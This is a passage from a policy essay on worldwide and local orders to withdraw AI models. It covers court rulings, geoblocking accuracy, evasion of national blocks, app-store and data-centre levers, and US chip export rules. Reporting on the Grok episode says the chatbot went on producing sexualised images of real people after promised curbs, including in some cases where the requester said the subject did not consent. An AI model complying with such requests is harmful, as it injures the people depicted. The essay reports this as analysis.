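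Writing a week before Kennett's ruling, Svantesson (2024) argues in *Global content orders* that worldwide orders can be justified but should not be the default. He would give a court more latitude when the dispute and the defendant are closely connected to its country, and perhaps when the defendant is at fault. He urges more caution the more an order affects foreigners unconnected to the case, particularly their basic rights. In *Territorial Scope of Orders against Illegal Content Online*, De Miguel Asensio (2022) likewise treats the court's ground for hearing a case as decisive for how far its order can extend.

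Svantesson also asks courts to consider "scalability", or what would happen if every other country adopted the same approach. Australians who want their courts to decide what Norwegians can watch must be prepared for foreign courts to decide what Australians can watch. Under this test, a court could still issue a worldwide order, but it would have to justify the order with a rule it would accept from foreign courts.

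To decide whether an order is necessary and proportionate, he says, a court should consider how much compliance will cost, whether the order has a time limit, whether it will work and whether something milder would do. For content, he suggests asking whether a reasonable person would be concerned about a random stranger seeing it. An old debt matters mainly if someone who might do business with the debtor finds out about it, so a worldwide order to remove it is hard to justify. An intimate photograph published without consent can distress its subject whoever sees it.

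Svantesson wrote an expert opinion for Facebook in the Austrian case, so he isn't a neutral observer of worldwide orders. But he was hardly an advocate for X, since he thought the company should have voluntarily removed the stabbing video everywhere, even though Australian law did not require it to. He thought geoblocking satisfied the law because a block still counts as one even if people with the right tools can get around it.

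### When American courts refuse to help

If a developer refuses to comply with a worldwide order, the country that issued it usually needs help from the developer's home country to enforce it. After losing in Canada, Google sued Equustek in federal court in California, and Equustek did not defend the case. In November 2017 Judge Edward Davila temporarily blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States, and he made the block permanent the next month. He relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people publish.

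Google took this ruling back to British Columbia and asked the court to change the original order, as Abella had said it could. A judge refused in April 2018 because Google could obey the order without breaking American law, which gave it the right to keep Datalink's websites in its results but did not forbid it to remove them. Equustek kept its worldwide order but could not enforce it in the United States. The order still had some force in Canada, where Google did business.

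Section 230 might be less useful to an AI developer than to a search engine. A chatbot composes its own answers instead of linking to pages that other people wrote, so its developer may not be able to argue that the content came from someone else. The developer would have other defences, and a recent case about a British regulator gives some idea of how American judges might receive them.

The message board 4chan is based in the United States and says it has no operations or equipment abroad. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) includes court papers according to which 4chan has told advertisers it has more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7 per cent of them in the UK. In April 2025 Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risks from illegal content, and 4chan refused. Ofcom fined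 it £20,000 in October, followed by daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for not checking users' ages to keep children away from pornography.

4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. They argued that its demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech. They also complained that Ofcom had emailed its orders and bypassed the treaty under which the US and UK help each other with legal matters, according to *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*, a summary of the dispute by the law firm Katten.

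On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from lawsuits. The law makes an exception for commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator. He did not decide whether Ofcom had violated the forums' rights or whether it could collect its fines in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

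Contreras did, however, suggest that Ofcom would probably have to come to an American court to collect the penalties, and that 4chan could raise its constitutional objections there in its own defence. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they do not have to enforce foreign penalties at all. These remarks decided nothing, but they are discouraging for any foreign regulator hoping to make an American company pay. The point about penalties would apply to a fine for refusing to withdraw an AI model, even if the model's answers had no constitutional protection.

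Five weeks later Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of her evidence. Companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users instead, and three were operating as before.

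4chan's lawyer, Byrne (2026), claims in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* that only four of the roughly 200 American platforms that received Ofcom's orders refused to comply. If he is right, most companies don't use the protection that American courts might give them. But Ofcom asked for much less than a worldwide withdrawal. It wanted paperwork and age checks, and a company that objected could leave the UK.

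Byrne wants Congress to go further and pass the GRANITE Act, which was before both the House and the Senate in October. It would remove foreign regulators' immunity in cases like 4chan's, so that Americans could sue them in US courts. The HOMEFRONT Act, a separate House bill, would do much the same. The bills' supporters want to stop foreign censorship, and it is unclear whether either bill would cover an order to withdraw a dangerous AI model. If one did, a foreign regulator that sent such an order could be sued in the United States.

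### Why a model is different from a video

Most harm from online content occurs where people see the content, so a country can prevent much of it by blocking access at home. But if a model helps people break into computers, people abroad can use it to cause harm in that country. Suppose 2 per cent of such a model's users live in country D. If D blocks the model locally, the other 98 per cent can still use it against D's hospitals and power companies, while security engineers in D can no longer use it to find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. A local order could therefore leave D less safe than no order.

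The best argument for a worldwide order is that the harm inside the country comes largely from what people do outside it, so a local order would leave most of the problem in place. *Equustek* supports this argument because the harm in that case arose in the same way. The argument also fits the "effects" ground for regulating conduct abroad. The developer could comply by acting in one place, as Google could, at least for the service it runs itself.

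Svantesson's question about the random stranger also favours D, because a hospital has good reason to worry about any stranger, anywhere, having a tool that can break into its records. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on cross-border legal problems online, notes that governments and companies already try to remove some material globally, such as images of child abuse and terrorist content. But it finds no settled agreement on which circumstances are exceptional enough for one country to restrict content beyond its borders.

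But D would have a harder case to prove than Equustek did. Datalink was a known company that was already defying court orders, whereas D would be trying to stop attackers whom nobody has identified. A court would need evidence that the model made serious attacks substantially easier, and the developer would hold much of it. The attackers, like Datalink, would also be making their own decisions to break the law. The court still issued an order against Google, which had done nothing unlawful itself, but Google's help was essential to Datalink's business, and an attacker may have other tools.

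Withdrawing a model would also be far more disruptive. Google had to remove the websites of one seller, Datalink, from its search results, and did not claim that this was expensive. A model's developer would have to take it away from millions of people who use it to write letters or check invoices. A closer comparison would be an order to switch off Google's search engine because Datalink was using it.

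D could ask for something narrower, such as a filter that makes the model refuse to help anyone attack D's computers. But hospitals in D probably run much the same software as hospitals everywhere else, with the same weaknesses. An effective filter would therefore have to block certain kinds of hacking help for all users, including those who need it to protect their own systems. This is still much milder than withdrawal, and a court would want to know why it was not enough.

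### Who else would get the power?

If D can order a model withdrawn worldwide because it fears an attack, other countries can too, and some will have worse reasons. A government might call a model a threat to public order because it answers questions about a massacre or helps people avoid surveillance. In the Australian case, Kennett mentioned a similar concern that all sorts of regimes might use such a power, not all of them for benign purposes.

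Mistakes would also accumulate even if every government acted in good faith, so a power that seems safe when one careful state holds it may not be safe when every state does. Suppose each of 190 countries had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly ordering a worldwide withdrawal in a given year, and developers always obeyed. If the countries decided independently, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year would be 1 − 0.99^190, or about 85 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real governments influence each other and most would never issue such an order.

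These objections are strongest against a broad power to ban whatever a country considers dangerous. A court could adopt a narrower rule, for instance that a state may seek a worldwide order only when there is strong evidence that a model is enabling serious attacks on people or essential services. Many governments might let other states use that rule against their own companies, as Svantesson's scalability test requires. The rule would still depend on honest courts, because a government that controls its judges could claim to have met the standard.

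Disagreement about risk is harder to overcome. Abella could rely on the fact that most countries protect intellectual property. A judge in an AI case could likewise note that most countries outlaw breaking into computers, but those countries may still disagree about whether to withdraw a tool that can be used both to carry out attacks and to prevent them. A country with strong cyber defences might want its engineers to keep the model, while one whose hospitals run old software might want it withdrawn. Neither position is unreasonable, but a worldwide withdrawal order would impose the second country's choice on the first.

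People in other countries would also lose the model without having any say, as they do when the developer's own government withdraws it. A clinic in Nairobi that uses it to translate medical notes might not be able to appear before D's courts. Which government gave the order makes little difference to the clinic, but a court would probably give a lot of weight to a state's authority over its own companies.

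### What would persuade a court?

None of the rulings sets a test for AI. Taken together, they suggest that a court outside the developer's country might accept a worldwide order if the government could show most of the following:

- **Clear legal authority.** Kennett wanted a clear statement from Parliament, and CNIL lost because lawmakers had not provided for worldwide removal. A statute that expressly allowed worldwide orders against dangerous models would overcome this problem in the court that applied it. *Equustek* shows that some courts have general powers that may be enough without one.
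- **A real connection with the developer.** Google did business in British Columbia. A developer with an office and paying customers in the country is a much better candidate than one whose website merely happens to work there.
- **Serious harm that a local order can't prevent.** The government would need evidence that people outside the country were using the model, or were likely to use it, to cause serious harm inside it. A general fear of advanced AI would not be enough.
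- **A good chance of success.** Kennett saw little point in removing a video from X that people could watch elsewhere. An order against one model would be similarly weak if several others could do the same thing, as Anthropic said they could when Washington acted against Fable 5.
- **No milder alternative.** A court would probably expect the government to try a filter or the suspension of one capability before it asked for the whole model to go.
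- **A time limit and a way back to court.** Google had the right to ask for changes if the order conflicted with another country's law. Users and foreign governments should arguably have a similar right when a model is at stake.

A government that met all these conditions could still fail to get the model withdrawn. If the developer had little presence in the country, enforcement would depend on American courts, which have shown no willingness to help, and a judge who shared Kennett's dislike of unenforceable orders might refuse to issue the order for that reason alone. In that case D's government might do better to take its evidence to the government of the developer's country, which could order a worldwide withdrawal.

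## How well does geoblocking work for an AI model?

A government that can't get a model withdrawn everywhere usually has to settle for a local order, which works only if somebody can tell which users are in the country. In geoblocking, the provider does this, but network operators can also cut the connection without the provider's consent. *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* (2018), a study of websites that turn away visitors from developing countries, distinguishes who does the blocking from who ordered it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after a regulator's order. It refuses users in China under its own policy, and the Chinese state also blocks the service. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) found significant blocking of AI sites in China and Russia in March and April 2024 through DNS, the directory that computers use to find websites.

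### What a provider can check

A provider never sees where a person is. It sees clues, and each clue establishes something slightly different.

| Check | What it establishes | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet (IP) address | Where the connection seems to join the internet | VPNs, company networks, satellite links and roaming phones can all make it appear elsewhere |
| Billing country | Where a bank issued the card, or the address the customer gave | Free accounts have no card, and migrants often keep their old bank |
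| Phone number | Which country issued the number | People keep their numbers when they move |
| App-store region | The country set on the user's Apple or Google account | It says nothing about people who use the website |
| Device location | Where the phone or laptop is, often to within metres | The user can refuse to share it, and the provider has to trust the device |
| Identity document | Citizenship (a passport) or residence (a residence permit) | It doesn't show where the holder is today |

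Providers usually start with the internet address because every request carries one and the user doesn't have to do anything. They look up its location in a commercial database. In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four of these databases against 37,302 observations from known positions in 175 countries. Each database put fewer than 1 per cent of the observations in the wrong country.

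The databases did much worse at locating users within a country. The median error was 3 to 16 kilometres for fixed connections, depending on the database, but 179 to 207 kilometres for mobile networks. Errors that large matter little for an order covering all of France, but a lot for one covering British Columbia or Illinois, where many phone users live within 200 kilometres of the boundary.

The wrong-country errors are also clustered. Many are between neighbouring countries, such as Germany and France. Two of the databases placed 167 Fijian satellite connections in the United States. If a provider had relied on either database to restrict a model to the United States, people using those connections in Fiji would have had access.

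The 1 per cent figure makes geoblocking look more effective than it is. Nabi and colleagues removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, since these probably belonged to VPNs or shared networks. That was sensible for their purpose, because nobody knows the true location of such a user. But it means the figure describes people who aren't hiding their location, and they are the easiest to geoblock.

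A provider can catch more evasion by requiring several location checks to agree, but this also locks out more people who have done nothing wrong, such as a nurse from Manila who works in Dublin and still has a Philippine bank card and phone number.

### Place, residence and nationality

Suppose a Canadian engineer lives in Milan and is spending a week in Paris. Her hotel's internet address is French, her bank card is Italian and her passport is Canadian. If she switches from the hotel's network to her Italian phone plan, her address may become Italian, because a mobile operator often routes roaming customers' traffic through its own country.

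Whether an order covers her depends on whether it is based on location, residence or nationality. Italy's data-protection authority acted to protect people in Italy, and she isn't there this week. Clearview's settlement in Illinois concerned the state's residents, and a similar promise about residents of Italy would cover her wherever she travelled. The US letter of June 2026 was based on nationality and immigration status, so it covered her in Paris, in Milan and on a visit to Boston. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by those criteria, so it cut off everyone.

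The common checks mostly show where a user is, with some weak evidence of where they live. Only documents are much use for establishing nationality. A provider could ask hundreds of millions of people for their passports, but this would be slow and would create an attractive target for thieves. It would be especially hard to justify if the order came from a privacy regulator.

Regulators could avoid some of this trouble by basing orders on what a provider can observe. A provider can obey an order to refuse connections that appear to come from the country, and an inspector can test whether it has. The drawback is that regulators must accept from the start that some people in the country will still get through. Australia's eSafety Commissioner refused to accept this in the case of the stabbing video and lost.

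### The customer's customers

None of these checks covers the people who use a model through a business customer's account, and Anthropic couldn't see their nationality in June either. Suppose a firm in Dublin builds a translation app on a model's API, and someone in Milan uses it. The model's developer sees requests from an Irish company with an Irish bank account and a server in Ireland, which is accurate but doesn't help locate the user in Milan.

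The developer can require the Dublin firm, by contract, to block Italian users itself. The geoblock then depends on the firm's own checks, which the developer has few ways to inspect. When a cloud reseller provides access to the model, the developer may not even see the requests. Large employers can also hide users' locations unintentionally when they route all their staff's traffic through one office, so that a team in Milan seems to be working in London.

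GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy throughout the country's block on ChatGPT. This wasn't a breach, because the order was about ChatGPT and the personal data OpenAI collected through it. But a government that wanted to keep the underlying model out of the country would have had to deal with every product built on it.

### What programmers did when Italy lost ChatGPT

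Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT in April 2023 make a good natural experiment, because the block began abruptly and neighbouring countries kept their access. Economists have studied it using records of what each user did, and when, on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing finished software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that programmers had lost time looking for ways round the block. But such releases are rare, with about one a day for every 40 users, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

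The same economists later replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain and compares four working days on either side of the block. It found no significant change in overall output, so the first version's estimate of a 50 per cent fall should no longer be used. Italians did resolve fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the block, perhaps because ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing them down.

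Both versions also examine signs of evasion. On the first working day, Italian Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the level expected from trends in other EU countries, and over the week they averaged 21 points above the expected level. These points measure relative search interest, not the percentage of all searches. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by roughly a tenth among people connecting through its unlisted entry points and hardly at all among the rest.

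The searches are decent evidence that people tried to keep their access to ChatGPT, but poor evidence of how many succeeded. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on actual VPN use, and some people who searched for a tool may not have regained access. They also note that many organisations forbid such tools on work computers. A geoblock may therefore restrict law-abiding firms more than a determined person at home.

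A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block until four weeks after it. While ChatGPT was unavailable, Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 per cent and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. When it returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6 per cent more.

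The two teams probably disagree mainly because of the length of the studies, since four days is very short for software projects. They also used different control countries and measures of output. The 6.4 per cent drop is the more useful result for judging geoblocking, because output could hardly have fallen that much if nearly everyone had got round the block. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether VPNs or rival chatbots could have distorted their estimates and judged it unlikely.

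All these numbers are out of date as measures of how much AI helps programmers. ChatGPT in early 2023 was far worse at programming than the models of 2026, and a firm that lost today's models for a month would notice the loss much more.

### Countries the developer doesn't serve

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. At first it required new users to have both an internet address and a phone number from a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested how well these checks kept out scientists in those countries.

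Researchers trained a program to recognise ChatGPT's style, such as its frequent use of the word "delve", by showing it abstracts of scientific papers before and after ChatGPT had polished them. They then ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before publication. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries where ChatGPT was permitted. China's first major chatbot, Ernie Bot, did not open to the general public until the end of that month, so it can't easily explain the gap.

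In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, use did not differ significantly between permitted and unserved countries. Over the whole period, use was higher in unserved countries, by 7.9 percentage points for biology and medicine and 2.2 points for a mix of other sciences. The program wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 per cent of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, but at similar rates in both groups of countries.

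Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science. Very many scientists did get through, but it is harder to show that the restrictions made no difference. Chinese researchers have strong reasons to want help with English, so without restrictions their use might have been 40 per cent. Bao and colleagues try to address this by comparing only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and they still find higher use in the unserved ones. These countries differ in many other ways, though, and over 80 per cent of the preprints from unserved countries came from China. Bao and colleagues also warn that scientists may be better than other workers at getting round a block, and more motivated to do it.

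They attribute this to a trade in accounts and go-between services that sprang up soon after the launch. OpenAI seems to have accepted that its early checks let some users through. It kept detecting API traffic from China, and in July 2024 it took further steps against users in places it doesn't serve. It is not known how much traffic those steps stopped.

Evidence from Iran suggests that geoblocking can reduce chatbot use even where most people use VPNs. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of unofficial Iranian app stores, reports that more than 80 per cent of Iranians use a VPN to reach blocked websites. But *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026) found that Google searches about physics fell substantially in most countries as chatbots spread, while they held steady or rose in Iran. The likeliest reason is that fewer Iranian students had moved to chatbots, though search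 trends are an indirect measure and Iran's other troubles could have affected them.

Many people who are blocked from a model switch to another one. All the Chinese students interviewed for *Between Regulation and Accessibility* (2025) had used Chinese models, and some distrusted resellers of access to foreign ones because they couldn't be sure what happened to their data or whether the service was genuine. Microsoft (2026) estimates that DeepSeek has high market shares in countries such as Russia and Iran, which fits this pattern, but these estimates may be unreliable. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that Microsoft estimates AI use mainly from Windows computers whose owners share data with the company, and that it has limited data from Russia, Iran and, in part, China.

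Users switching to another model helps a regulator who objects to one company's conduct, but it undermines an order aimed at a capability that the replacement also has.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, is available inside X and as a separate app. Around the turn of the year, users were getting it to digitally undress real women and children in photographs. Indonesia announced a temporary block on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed the next day. Ang (2026) reports in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* that they were the first countries to act against Grok. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

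The night before, X had announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in bikinis or underwear, for any user anywhere. X would also geoblock the creation of such images in places where they are illegal, both through that account and in the Grok feature inside X. TechSpot names the UK as one of those places.

Reporters soon found the tools still working. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a check on 15 January in which free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's own website and app. A free account in California could still produce images of people in bikinis. Nine Reuters journalists uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to sexualise them. dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized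 photos of people* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round, between 14 and 16 January. In some cases the journalists had told it that the person in the picture did not consent. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that the public Grok account had improved but the chatbot still complied.

The main failure in these tests was that X had restricted some ways of reaching Grok and left others open. The tests don't show that X misjudged anyone's location. A model that people can reach through an account, a button, a website and an app needs the same block on all four, and a company in a hurry can easily miss one.

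The government blocks were short. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, once its regulator confirmed that X had added safeguards, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February. An official quoted in RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) said the return was conditional and followed a written commitment from X. The Philippine date is less certain. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access, but Indonesia had not yet done so.

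The blocks worked quite well as a bargaining tool, since three governments got promises from X within about three weeks. It is more doubtful that X fixed the product. Two days after Indonesia lifted its block, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that the problem continued.

Even if the blocks had worked perfectly, they could not have fully protected Indonesian women, because they only stopped people in Indonesia from using Grok. A man in California could still upload a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. But most people who abuse a classmate's or colleague's picture presumably live near the victim, so a local block should still prevent many abusive images.

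### A million users or one attacker

If 10 million people in a country use a model and a geoblock keeps out 90 per cent of them, one million still have access.

If the order was meant to protect privacy, a regulator could reasonably call the geoblock a success. Nine million people have stopped sending their personal data to the company. If everyone's data faced the same risk, the harm has fallen by 90 per cent, and most of the remaining users have gone to some trouble to keep their access. The same reasoning largely applies to an order about sexualised images, because each image is a separate injury and fewer users should mean fewer images.

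Suppose the government fears that the model can help someone shut down a hospital's computers, and that 20 of the 10 million users would try it. If the block has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others, two will keep their access on average. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. To get that below 10 per cent, the block would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each would-be attacker.

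Even 90 per cent is too high for attackers, because it is an average over all users, most of whom give up or switch to another chatbot at the first refusal. An attacker has a much stronger reason to persist than those users, or than the Chinese scientists who got through to ChatGPT in 2023, mostly for help with their English. The calculation also leaves out attackers in other countries, whom a local block doesn't affect.

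A geoblock would still slow some attackers and deter people who are only curious. But for a capability that one person can misuse badly, a provider would do better to approve specific users than to block locations. Anthropic did this when it offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners, and the Commerce Department did it when it readmitted a list of approved organisations. A company can properly investigate a few hundred organisations, including how they control their staff's access, but it could never do that for 10 million people. The drawback is that an approved list shuts out everyone else, including people in countries that never asked for a block.

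## Whom else can a government order, and what if the weights are public?

A developer with no staff or money in a country can refuse to geoblock its model there. But it still needs other companies to carry its traffic, distribute its app, collect its fees and house its machines. Some of those companies have offices in the country, so the government can order them to act instead.

### Companies within reach

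| Company | What an order to it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Ordinary connections from the country to the model's website, app and API | VPN connections, and products that foreign firms have built on the model |
| App store | New downloads and updates of the app | The website, the API and apps already on people's phones |
| Cloud reseller | The copies it offers to customers in the country | The developer's own service and copies on rival clouds |
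| Payment firm | Subscriptions and API bills paid from the country | Free use, and accounts that someone pays for from abroad |
| Data centre | Copies on machines in the country | Copies in every other country |

An internet provider can refuse to look up the model's web address, or it can block all traffic to the machines behind that address. Users can get round the first measure by switching to a foreign look-up service. The second is harder to evade, but unrelated services often share the same IP addresses, so if the model runs on a large cloud, the provider may also cut off a bank or a hospital. Neither measure affects products that foreign firms have built on the model, because their servers contact it from abroad.

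Cutting off payments would achieve little against DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free. It could put pressure on a developer that relies on subscriptions, but it would not remove the model.

Cloud resellers are probably the easiest to persuade. Amazon has too much business in most countries to ignore a fine as Clearview has. The American resellers' copies of Claude did go offline in June 2026. A government could order a reseller's local sales company to stop offering the model even if none of the machines running it were in the country.

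A government could make the model much harder for ordinary users to reach by combining all these orders, but determined users and foreign products built on the model would still get through. The government would first need a law authorizing such orders, which Berlin's data-protection authority seems to have lacked.

### Berlin asks Apple and Google to block DeepSeek

On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, who heads the authority, gave DeepSeek three choices. It could remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp could have fined the company but decided against it because she couldn't enforce a fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore.

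Kamp turned to the app stores instead. On 27 June she reported the DeepSeek app to Apple's and Google's Irish companies as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). She had coordinated this with the authorities of three other German states. The reports relied on Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to the company hosting it. The company must consider the report and decide what to do.

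Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* reports that by August Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not answered. Both eventually refused. According to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, the authority will complain through the companies' internal complaints systems and may then go to an out-of-court dispute body. Such a body cannot bind the companies either.

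A notice under Article 16 can still have legal force, because under EU law a hosting company can lose its protection from liability if it learns of plainly illegal content and leaves it up. But DeepSeek's app was not plainly illegal. Kamp's case rested on the rules for transferring data abroad, and Christakis argues that those rules don't apply when users send their data straight to a company in China. To judge the app illegal, Apple and Google would have had to settle a question on which specialists disagree.

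Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects to giving app stores that job at all. It warns that they could become judges of complicated privacy disputes, and that non-binding notices could lead to an app being treated as illegal in one EU country and legal in another. Both are good reasons to be wary of notices, but they are weaker objections to a regulator's binding order, which the companies could challenge in court. The Digital Services Act provides for orders against illegal content, but an authority needs a power under another law to issue one. Kamp's powers under privacy law mainly cover companies that process personal data or decide how others process it, and Apple and Google could say that they only distribute DeepSeek's app.

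DeepSeek had itself removed its app from the app stores in Italy and South Korea. It refused to do so in Germany, and the app stayed available there. Even if Apple and Google had agreed to remove it, Germans could have kept using the website and the copies already on their phones, as Italians and Koreans did.

### Switching off the machines

The country where the servers are located can act much more forcefully, because it doesn't need the developer's cooperation. Its police can enter a data centre, and its courts can order the company that runs the building to disconnect particular machines. The copies on those machines then stop working for users everywhere, but the developer can send their requests to copies in other countries.

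Anthropic already spreads requests between sites with spare capacity. How quickly it can redirect new requests to other sites depends on what it already has there. If the model is loaded and ready, this should take seconds or minutes. Answers in progress would fail, and users would have to ask again.

A site without a copy of the weights needs one first, but copying them is fairly quick. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but the compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large Chinese model, take up about 1.4 terabytes. Copying that much over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes. The developer also has to load the file onto the chips and test it. In all, this might take a few hours if suitable machines are free.

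Finding free machines is the hard part of replacing a closed site. Suppose a developer serves a model from four equal sites, one of them in country B, and each is 60 per cent busy. If B closes its site, the other three take over its work and become 80 per cent busy. Users might notice slightly slower answers. If all four sites had been 80 per cent busy, the remaining three would need 107 per cent of their capacity, and about one request in sixteen would go unanswered.

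A developer with *n* equal sites can lose one without turning anyone away only if the sites are running at no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of capacity, which is 75 per cent for four sites and 90 per cent for ten. If B houses half of all the machines, the limit is 50 per cent. Few developers are likely to keep that much in reserve because idle chips are expensive, though they could make room by limiting free users or pausing research.

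Users might barely notice an order from a country with a tenth of the machines running the model, but an order from a country with half of them could mean slower answers and tighter usage limits worldwide. The effect would fade as the developer rented more chips. Renting a few hundred might take days, but replacing a large data centre could take many months if somebody had to build a new one.

Some customers, such as a bank that has paid to keep its processing in one country, would lose the service if that country shut down the machines there. If the bank's contract allowed processing anywhere in the EU, its requests could move from Ireland to Germany, for example. An order from one member state would therefore affect customers with EU-wide contracts much less than orders from all member states together.

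### Withholding the chips

The United States also has some influence over machines in other countries, because most advanced AI chips are American designs. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses that influence to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia chips in places such as Malaysia without importing them into China. BIS, the export-control bureau that sent Anthropic the letter in June, says in its press release that it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round its limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

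The rule adds a licence requirement for exporting or transferring advanced chips anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it applies when the supplier knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also applies if the data centre provides that power to companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places.

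"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the precision of the calculations. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a popular model from 2022. Data centres that share work and data as a single unit count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two linked buildings.

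AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's more precise account, the licence requirement applies to the physical chips and depends on how someone plans to use them. BIS can therefore regulate cloud computing without arguing that a user in Beijing who sends a request to Malaysia has received an export, an argument it had to make about Claude in June. Data-centre operators now have good reason to find out where their customers' parent companies are based.

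In the same rule, BIS formally abolished the regulations' separate category for AI model weights. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation that created the category. To withdraw another American model through export controls, the US government will probably have to write to the developer again or make a new rule.

### Slower models or stopped models?

The November rule should slow the development of new Chinese models. Sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Its rival Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026 but may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later.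 The rule is only part of the reason for that delay, because American developers have also become better at stopping rivals from distilling their models.

None of this turns off a model that Moonshot or Z.AI has already finished. Training a large model requires thousands of linked chips for weeks or months, but a finished model can run on a single powerful server. If a laboratory loses half its chips, it can keep its current model running by postponing the next one.

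The rule could still disrupt existing services. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If an operator drops its Chinese customers instead, any chatbot they run on its machines has to move. Under the rule, operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", so the penalty may matter mainly to those that want to buy more American chips.

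BIS was more lenient in guidance dated 31 May. The guidance did not, "until further notice", require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had if they otherwise followed the regulations (BIS, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance didn't define "bona fide". By November BIS was willing to put pressure on existing services, but it still had no way to switch off a chip in Malaysia.

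Chips inside China are even harder to control. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Both figures are uncertain because smuggling is done in secret. The November rule can reduce remote access, but chips already in China will keep working.

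Chinese laboratories are also adapting. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that they may train their models at home and run them overseas. That would make sense if they can rent small blocks of chips, each below the threshold, from several unconnected operators, since running a model doesn't require one large cluster.

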